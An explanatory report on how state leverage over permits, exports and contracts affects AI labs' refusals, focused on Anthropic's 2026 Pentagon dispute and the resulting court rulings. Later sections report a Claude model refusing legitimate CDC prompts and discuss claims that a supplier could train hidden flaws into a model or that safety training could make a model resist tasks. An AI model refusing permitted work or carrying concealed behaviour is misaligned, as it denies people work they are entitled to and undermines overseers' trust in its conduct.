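# How dependence on state permits and infrastructure shapes AI labs' ability to refuse government demands

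## What frontier labs need from the state, and how need becomes bargaining power

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are private, but much of what they depend on comes from governments or needs a government's permission. Their data centres need electricity and building permits. Their chips and models cross borders under export law, many of their researchers live in the United States on work visas, and some of their customers are government departments. Each of these gives some government a lever, meaning something it can grant, withhold or impose that changes the consequences of refusal for the lab.

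Labs sometimes have reason to refuse a government demand because it conflicts with their safety commitments, the rules most of them have published about how they will build, release or let others use their models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to agree that the US military could use its model Claude for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for every customer. Whether a lab can keep its commitments through disputes like these depends on what pressure the government can apply, how quickly it takes effect, and what the government would lose by applying it.

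### What a lab needs and who controls it

| What the lab needs | Who controls it | How fast a refusal or withdrawal hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Power, land and building permits | Local governments (zoning, construction), states (air permits, utility regulation), federal agencies (environmental review, federal land) | Months to years; little effect on a site already running |
| Export licences for chips | US Commerce Department; foreign governments along the supply chain | Months, as deliveries slip |
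| Permission to offer models to foreign users | US Commerce Department | Days, sometimes hours |
| Public contracts | Mostly federal agencies; also states and foreign governments | Days to months |
| Freedom to supply other government contractors | Federal agencies, chiefly the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) | Days; nervous customers may leave sooner |
| Security clearances | Federal agencies | Months to obtain, days to suspend |
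| Visas for staff | Federal agencies | Months, as renewals fall due |
| Approval of deals with cloud and chip companies | US and foreign competition authorities | Usually years |
| Access to foreign markets | Foreign governments | Days for a ban, years for new legislation |

These speeds are approximate, but the federal executive holds nearly all the fast levers. An agency can normally end a contract at its own convenience. The Commerce Department can send one company an is-informed letter, a notice that a specified export now needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. Such a letter can affect domestic business too, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Permits are slower, and authority over them is scattered across levels of government. The federal government cannot issue a county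 building permit, for example.

Governments also gain leverage by helping labs build. Chen, in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, describes how the Trump administration has sped up data centre construction. Three executive orders encourage agencies to use categorical exclusions, which let a class of projects skip the usual environmental analysis, and agencies also have orders to find federal land to lease to developers. Chen objects that communities lose their chance to oppose projects. The labs face a different problem, because a company that has scheduled its construction around faster approvals has something to lose if officials return it to the slower process.

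jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, writes as someone who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, and makes a similar point about visas. The government could speed up renewals for staff at cooperative labs and let the rest wait. It could also demand clearances for some kinds of AI work and then hand out exemptions selectively. jhallard expects regulatory pressure of this kind to be better at slowing a disfavoured lab than at making a favoured one more capable. The essay is a thought experiment, and jhallard disclaims any legal expertise.

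In October 2026 Anthropic made public its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The company told investors that its political positions could bring investigations, new licensing requirements, and worse treatment in procurement, security clearances and immigration, though it described no actual visa case (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the disputes already open, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of the export controls. Securities law rewards companies for naming every risk they can think of, so the filing is weak evidence that the government will use these powers, but better evidence of where the company's lawyers think it is exposed.

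Foreign governments have fewer ways to pressure American labs, but the ones they have matter. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's IPO filing. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, identifies a risk in the same filing that Washington could bar the company from serving customers with links to China, and that Beijing could respond by limiting access to American models.

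### What governments need from labs

The state's most direct need from AI labs is military and intelligence capability. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by Palantir, a defence software company, and cleared for material up to "secret". Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model used in classified systems. Once an armed force builds its routines around a model, it needs the supplier to keep providing access.

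Governments also want the investment that AI brings. Chen cites a calculation that US output would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information processing technology. The calculation overstates how much growth depended on that investment, since much of the equipment is imported, and imports add nothing to GDP. Still, an administration that boasts of the boom has a reason not to frighten the investors behind it.

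The state probably needs the next model most. jhallard calls access to an existing model a depreciating asset, because within a quarter the model falls behind the best commercial systems, and within a year perhaps behind what hobbyists can run at home. To stay at the frontier, the government needs the lab to keep producing new models, which depends on a fairly small number of researchers who are wealthy, mobile and often ideologically committed. Officials who replace a chief executive still can't make those researchers work eighty-hour weeks. In jhallard's scenario, the government wins every confrontation but ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

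That protection may be weakening, as jhallard concedes. If AI takes over most of a lab's research, a handful of executives will matter more than hundreds of researchers, and governments know how to pressure executives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) shows that this process has begun, reporting that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research.

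Governments could also lose power over labs. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easy to find and control. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI and the political influence of AI companies among the things that could weaken government control, and rates the dependence as harder to reverse. Theories of regulatory capture describe how such political influence can lead regulation to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. The state's leverage over labs and society's dependence on AI could easily both grow, which would make labs easier to take over from the top but harder to shut down.

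### Dependence, outside options and hold-up

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of how dependence creates power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He held that one party's power over another equals the second party's dependence on the first. Dependence rises with how much a party wants what the other controls and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. When two parties depend heavily on each other, each has a good deal of power over the other, but neither has much of an advantage.

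Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They asked how important a resource is to the organisation, how much discretion others have over its allocation and use, and how few alternatives exist. A Pentagon contract scores low on importance for a lab with large commercial sales. An export licence for its best models scores high on all three criteria, because only one government can issue it and officials have wide discretion.

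Bargaining theorists call what a party gets without an agreement its outside option. Anthropic's outside option to government business is selling to its other customers. No single customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest together supplied about a quarter, according to the investment research firm Sacra. The weakness in this spread of customers is Anthropic's reliance on distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, which also sell to the Pentagon. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through such partners, according to Eastmoney.

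The government has been developing alternatives to Anthropic. By mid-June 2026, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). The department announced this during a public quarrel, and the number of workflows moved doesn't show whether the replacements work equally well. Still, four months is quick for a move of this size, and each workflow moved makes it easier for the department to ignore Anthropic's next refusal.

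A lab also loses bargaining power once it has spent money on a site. Oliver Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) examines investments that are worth much less outside the relationship they were made for. Once the money is spent, the investor can no longer shop around, and the other party may demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $10 billion on a data centre and could recover $6 billion by moving the chips elsewhere. Before construction, counties compete to have it. Once the building stands, an authority that can delay the final permit could in principle extract concessions worth up to $4 billion before the lab would do better to walk away. The risk of making future developers warier restrains the authority somewhat, though perhaps not much if its officials leave office soon.

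Hold-up can also favour the lab, and this is the Pentagon's strongest argument. A military that has trained its people and built its classified software around one company's model has sunk costs of its own. If that company can then decide which lawful operations the model will support, a private supplier has a veto over decisions that belong to an elected government. Anthropic answers that it had set limits on what it was selling, and that a customer who dislikes them can buy from someone else.

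### Contractual and sovereign power

That answer is a good one when the government is a customer. A customer has contractual power, which is the power to choose its suppliers and its terms. A lab that loses the sale keeps its other buyers, so contractual power is limited to the government's own spending. Sovereign power is the power to do what only a government can do, which is to license, prohibit, penalise and compel. A lab that is refused an export licence can't get one from anyone else. It can go to court, lobby the legislature or try to leave the country, but all of these take time.

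Some measures start as the first kind and turn into the second. A supply chain risk designation is a national-security finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems and contracts. The government can defend it as a buyer's decision about what goes into its own equipment. But it also affects companies that sell to the government, and if officials tell defence contractors to stop dealing with a lab altogether, it becomes a secondary boycott. Even the narrower designation can affect other companies' business. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Figma, a design software company, warned investors that Anthropic's designation might hurt Figma's own federal sales because it had built features for government customers on Claude.

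The state's most extreme option is to seize a lab outright. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) points out that federal, state and local governments can all take private property, including company shares. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" but puts no other limit on what they may take. In Porcaro's simplest case, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, and the government pays $200 million and owns it. By the same calculation, Anthropic would cost $1.4 trillion at the valuation it was seeking in November 2026. Porcaro thinks the real price might be much lower. Even at a steep discount, the purchase would be enormous, and by jhallard's argument the researchers might not stay.

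### When a lab refuses

A simple rule ties these pieces together. A lab refuses a demand when complying would cost it more than the loss it expects from refusing. That expected loss is a sum over all the levers:

**Expected loss = Σ (yearly value at stake × chance that the state uses the lever × years until relief)**

A lab gets relief when it replaces what it lost or a court intervenes. In weighing a refusal, the lab needs to count only how much refusing raises the chance of state action, because a compliant lab may face export controls too. The state uses a lever when it expects to gain more than it loses. Its gains include the use it wanted and the warning to other labs, while its losses include access to the model, the cost of switching to another, and the risk that a judge narrows its powers.

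Suppose a hypothetical lab has revenue of $60 billion a year and each lever moves with probability 1.

| Lever (all figures invented) | Yearly value at stake | Time until relief | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government cancels its contract | $0.1 billion | 1 year | $0.1 billion |
| Contractors stop buying from the lab | $3 billion | 27 days | $0.22 billion |
| Order halts models that bring in 40% of revenue | $24 billion | 18 days | $1.2 billion |

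The total cost is about $1.5 billion, or nine days' revenue, and the contract that started the dispute accounts for less than a tenth of it. Halting the models costs the lab about $66 million a day, so within two days the halt costs more than losing the contract for a full year. Even if the chance of a halt were only one in ten, the expected loss would be $120 million, still more than the certain loss of the contract.

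A government's bargaining power over a lab depends as much on how long it can disrupt the lab's other business as on how much of that business it can reach. If no court intervened for a year, the contractors' boycott would cost $3 billion instead of $0.22 billion, and a year-long halt would cost $24 billion. A lab that can afford to lose the government contract many times over may be unable to afford the losses that build up before a court rules. The size of the contract the government can cancel therefore has almost no effect on its power to make the lab comply.

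This calculation omits some factors that would raise the estimated loss and others that would lower it. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, since a model that nobody is using costs little to run. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the two models Anthropic withdrew in June were expensive to serve, and that subscribers were to have them for only two weeks before paying extra. By that reasoning, the order ended a subsidy early, and its first days cost Anthropic less than a revenue figure implies.

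But not all customers come back when the order lapses. Anthropic told investors that the Pentagon dispute could lead buyers to delay purchases, drop them, or demand extra contractual protection, however the litigation ends. Axios made the same point about the whole sector, since businesses now have a regulatory reason to spread their work across several AI suppliers. The formula should therefore use the time until trust returns, which may be much longer than the time until a court rules. Anthropic estimates that what it calls government retaliation could cost it billions, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. A company seeking urgent relief has a strong incentive to estimate high, but the worked example suggests that losses in the billions are plausible if relief is slow.

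The consequences of complying are harder to estimate. Some are commercial, such as staff resigning or the loss of customers who chose the lab for its commitments. The rest is the harm the commitment was meant to prevent. Each lab has to decide for itself how much weight to give that harm, so two labs under the same government pressure can reasonably reach different decisions.

### The real scale

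Anthropic's accounts, now public, are similar to the invented lab's. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. That revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The company also had $146.6 billion in liquidity, counting cash, short-term investments and an available credit line. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which went through the first version of the filing, remarked on how little of the money it had raised the company had spent.

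A lab in that position can withstand a short dispute. An 18-day halt of 40% of sales would cost it about $1.3 billion, less than 1% of its liquidity. A long dispute would be harder to withstand because of the company's spending commitments. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate, so the company needs to keep growing or raising money, and a long dispute with Washington could interfere with both.

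jhallard sketches one way this could happen, in an invented scenario that the essay does not offer as a forecast. Investors start to price in political risk, the lab's valuation falls, fundraising gets harder and the computing commitments begin to look shaky, all before the government has seized anything. So far sales show little sign of such a spiral. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over a year that included both the February ban and the June order. Growth did slow in the third quarter, from 144% to 47% over the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz put that down mainly to a rough patch in the quality of its models relative to rivals'. One year of extraordinary demand is a lenient test, though, and a lab with flat sales might have fared much worse.

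Some of the commitments are also less binding than others. About $213.8 billion of the total carries termination rights or conditions that must be met before the arrangements take effect, including partners' financing and regulatory approval, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If an authority refuses a permit for one of those projects, Anthropic may lose the capacity without owing the money. An order to stop selling its models would not release it in this way, and the payments on the other $680 billion or so would still fall due.

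## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms

The contract at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, slightly more than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. But the government's response to the refusal applied to every federal agency and, on paper, to every company that does business with the US military.

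Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on 9 March 2026. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and took a harsh view of the government's motives. But the government contested few of the facts, and many of them come from its own emails and memoranda.

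### Claude in military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, models that Anthropic built for national security customers and delivered through partners' platforms. Anthropic trained these models to work with classified material that the commercial version might refuse. It also loosened its usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which news reports usually call fully autonomous weapons.

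Anthropic could enforce these two restrictions only by contract. It couldn't see what military users typed into Claude and couldn't block a prohibited use. Claude Gov logged a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the logging software couldn't intervene. The company would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody disclosed it.

The government vetted Anthropic while the restrictions were in place. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months on checks before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified work. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. In August the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. Pentagon officials called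 Claude "far and away the best" model, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had identified a supply chain risk at Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

### The demand and the deadline

By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon asked it in September 2025 to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The demand came when the two began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

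Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could contribute to the deaths of American troops or civilians. The company also objected to surveillance. It worried that a programme could be legal and still intrusive, because Congress had not anticipated what AI can do with enormous quantities of information about Americans. It also thought Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but probably strengthen the objection to surveillance, since they can infer more from the same data.

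From December to early March, Amodei exchanged courteous emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how "these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

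Meanwhile, the department hardened its general policy. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. One of its headings read "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". From then on Anthropic was asking for an exception to a department-wide rule, which Michael would have found harder to grant than a concession in a single negotiation.

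Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns. He did not call Claude unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively,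 he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the department had no immediate use for the permission it was demanding, and the two sides were bargaining over who would decide about future uses. The Pentagon did not want a supplier's contract to settle that question, and Anthropic wanted more than a statement of intent, which the next Secretary could abandon without telling anyone.

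Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### What the government did

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth posted a little over an hour later. Over the following days the government formalized part of what they had announced.

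| Measure | Who ordered it | What it cut off | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban across all agencies | Trump, 27 February | All federal use of Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out | The post cited none |
| Secondary boycott | Hegseth, 27 February | "Any commercial activity" between Anthropic and companies that do business with the military | Government lawyers later conceded that there was none |
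| Supply chain risk designations | Hegseth, 3 March | Anthropic's role as a supplier or subcontractor in Pentagon technology purchases | Two procurement security statutes |
| Cancelled agreement | Hegseth, by April | The two-year deal worth up to $200 million | Ordinary procurement rules would have been enough |

Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's contractual right to end the agreement. Its brief lists other ordinary tools the department could have used: declining to award new contracts, negotiating Anthropic's removal as a subcontractor or, in an extreme case, beginning debarment, which gives the company notice and a chance to reply. Accounts differ on whether the agreement ended. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that Hegseth had cancelled it, while government lawyers later argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

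The president's ban across agencies was more than a purchasing decision. Each agency can choose its own software, but he made the choice for all of them, permanently, including agencies that have nothing to do with warfare. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

Hegseth's boycott applied state power to companies that had no part in the dispute. Read literally, it covered Amazon and Google, two Pentagon suppliers that resell Claude and each own at least a tenth of Anthropic. Government lawyers later asked the court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no authority to order it. Yet Hegseth never withdrew the post announcing the boycott, and at a hearing in March the same lawyers would not agree to an order blocking the boycott.

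The designations are based on two laws that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of government technology. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 Act, covers a wider range of technology purchases and can start a process that excludes a supplier from the whole government. Congress passed the 2018 Act with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in mind. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier designation under Section 4713.

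In practice, the Section 4713 designation restricts contractors more than the Section 3252 designation does. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's commentary, reports that government lawyers read the Section 3252 designation narrowly. Under that reading, contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. For Section 4713, the government told the appeals court that contractors may not use Anthropic's products at all while working on department contracts. Courts have since blocked the Section 3252 designation and upheld the Section 4713 designation.

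Officials produced the formal reasons after the announcement. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day. By the end of that week, the department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Anthropic did not see Michael's assessment until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

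### What refusal cost

Agencies began cutting access within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency said the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the next few days, the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security also took steps against Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

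Private customers reacted almost as fast. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about what the government's actions meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns. Law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their relationships with the company. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA has no role in defence, so the partner was reacting either to the ban across agencies or to the risk of association with Anthropic.

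Other companies were also harmed. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. These companies had no clear guidance on how to handle products that already included work produced with Claude's help.

Anthropic feared much larger losses. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The growth rates in its later accounts imply sales of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. An illustrative loss of $3 billion would have equalled about 57 days' sales when the company made the estimate, and about 16 days' sales by the third quarter.

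The full measures lasted only 27 days, until Lin blocked them on 26 March, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right. Government lawyers cited Anthropic's revenue growth during the spring as evidence that it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after the court had stepped in. That reasoning is sound for the agency ban and the boycott, but Lin's order did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which stayed in force throughout. Anthropic's sales grew very quickly despite that designation, which suggests that the company could withstand exclusion from Pentagon work. The boycott might have done much more harm, but there is no way to tell from the spring figures.

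### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's replies

Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. In it, he described a danger that had grown during the talks. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and asked for an approval role in operations, then turned hostile in the press and questioned the military's use of Claude during active operations.

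The department mainly objected to a private veto. If a supplier adds its own prohibitions, officers have to consider how the company might interpret a phrase like "mass surveillance" before they use its tool in a lawful operation. This problem exists even if the company acts in good faith. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real operational uncertainty when a supplier of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

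Anthropic replied that it had no veto because it couldn't see or stop what the military did with Claude, and Amodei said he knew of no mission that the restrictions had obstructed. The company also denied ever seeking an approval role. As evidence that it had, Michael cited a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility rather than a demand for control. But Michael had a point, because a supplier that officers must call before an operation can go ahead does have an approval role in it, even if the supplier expects to say yes. That role would have covered only the two prohibited uses, which the Pentagon said it did not plan.

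Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn technical evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that the company cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. To change the behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to use it. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim about interference during operations.

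The Pentagon kept a narrower claim, that a supplier could train a hidden flaw into a future model before delivering it. Nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model will behave, and testers might miss behaviour that appears only in situations they did not think to try. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it remained unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September they formed the majority that found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

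The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. But it said it had less reason to trust Anthropic, because a buyer who can't inspect a product has to rely on the seller's intentions, and Anthropic had strong moral objections to some things the military might want to do. Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly subverted the system. That argument is persuasive about deliberate sabotage, but it is less reassuring about a model that resists certain tasks because of its safety training, since Anthropic does train Claude to follow human values. The military would want to know about any such resistance before relying on any lab's model, and good testing and full disclosure by the supplier would help it find out.

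The government's example of a Claude model refusing official work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the result or suspected malice. The episode shows that safeguards designed for the public can interfere with legitimate government work, which is a reason to use a specially adapted model like the one the Pentagon already had.

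There is less evidence about the disputed military operation. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a company that supplied the department with operational software, but he did not claim that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. It is unclear from the court record whether the executive was raising a moral objection or asking whether Claude was capable of the task. Before 27 February, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the military's use of Claude in the operation.

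The government also cited an internal memo by Amodei, which The Information, a technology news site, published on 4 March. In it, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about them. The memo may well have damaged relations, but Hegseth had signed the designations the day before it was published.

For other labs, it matters whether the government acted against Anthropic for refusing or for doing so in public. Lin concluded that the government was punishing public criticism, partly because it had accepted the same restrictions for two years and raised the supply chain threat only after the argument reached the press. On that reading, a lab that refuses quietly might lose only its contract. The government maintained that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. In an April order reproduced in The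 Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals judges also said the refusal itself prompted the designation. If they are right, staying silent would have done little to protect Anthropic.

### Signs that the government still needed Anthropic

Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a "betrayal" in a post on 27 February and, in the same announcement, required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic argued that no one would keep a suspected saboteur's software in military systems for that long. The department could reasonably answer that removing a model overnight from systems that depend on it would be dangerous too. On either account, the Pentagon could not immediately do without Claude.

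Negotiations also continued after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Lin took the email as evidence that the stated fear of sabotage was a pretext. Michael may instead have wanted a deal and seen the designation as a way to press for one, which would mean that the department valued Claude enough to keep bargaining for it. Neither explanation fits well with a real fear of sabotage.

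The government's interest widened in April. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity through a programme called Project Glasswing. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access and committed resources at no cost to its national security customers. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time cited by Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

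NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, whose chief information officer had ordered every component to stop using Anthropic's products. The government did not explain these projects to Lin. An official could think a model is safe enough for finding software flaws but too risky for running operations, and different agencies may have disagreed. But the designation covered all of Anthropic's products, and within two months officials were accommodating the use of one of them.

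This need gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but it did not get the Section 4713 designation lifted. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was moving its own work to other models.

### Anthropic's federal business since the rulings

By late 2026, Anthropic's position depended on which part of the government was buying. Lin's rulings lifted the ban across agencies, so civilian departments may use Claude again but can still choose a rival. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported after the August ruling that the government would probably appeal.

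Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon business. The 180-day period for removing its products ended in early September, and on 25 September the appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its petition, the company argued that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported.

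Defence contractors now have to decide whether to keep using Claude for their non-Pentagon work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely. The designation does not require that, but a contractor that keeps Claude for commercial work has to make sure that nobody uses it on a Pentagon project. Some will find it cheaper to buy one model for everything. Hegseth had no authority to order a complete boycott of Anthropic, but each contractor that drops Claude for this reason partly brings one about.

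## What the courts decided about punishing a supplier that refuses

Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon because it won one of its two lawsuits and lost the other. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded a supplier that rejected an essential contract term. Both courts examined the same refusal, and the government relied largely on the same four-page memo by Emil Michael in both cases.

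### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Congress set different rules for challenging actions under each. As Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a supplier excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review the exclusion. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in an ordinary trial court. The president's ban and Hegseth's boycott rested on neither statute, and only the California court reviewed them.

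| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the government may protect | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, and the data on it |
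| What officials must do first | Consult procurement officials, and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Make the same written findings, after giving the supplier notice and a chance to respond |
| Main safeguard or exception | The Secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered | An agency head may delay notice if national security urgently requires it |

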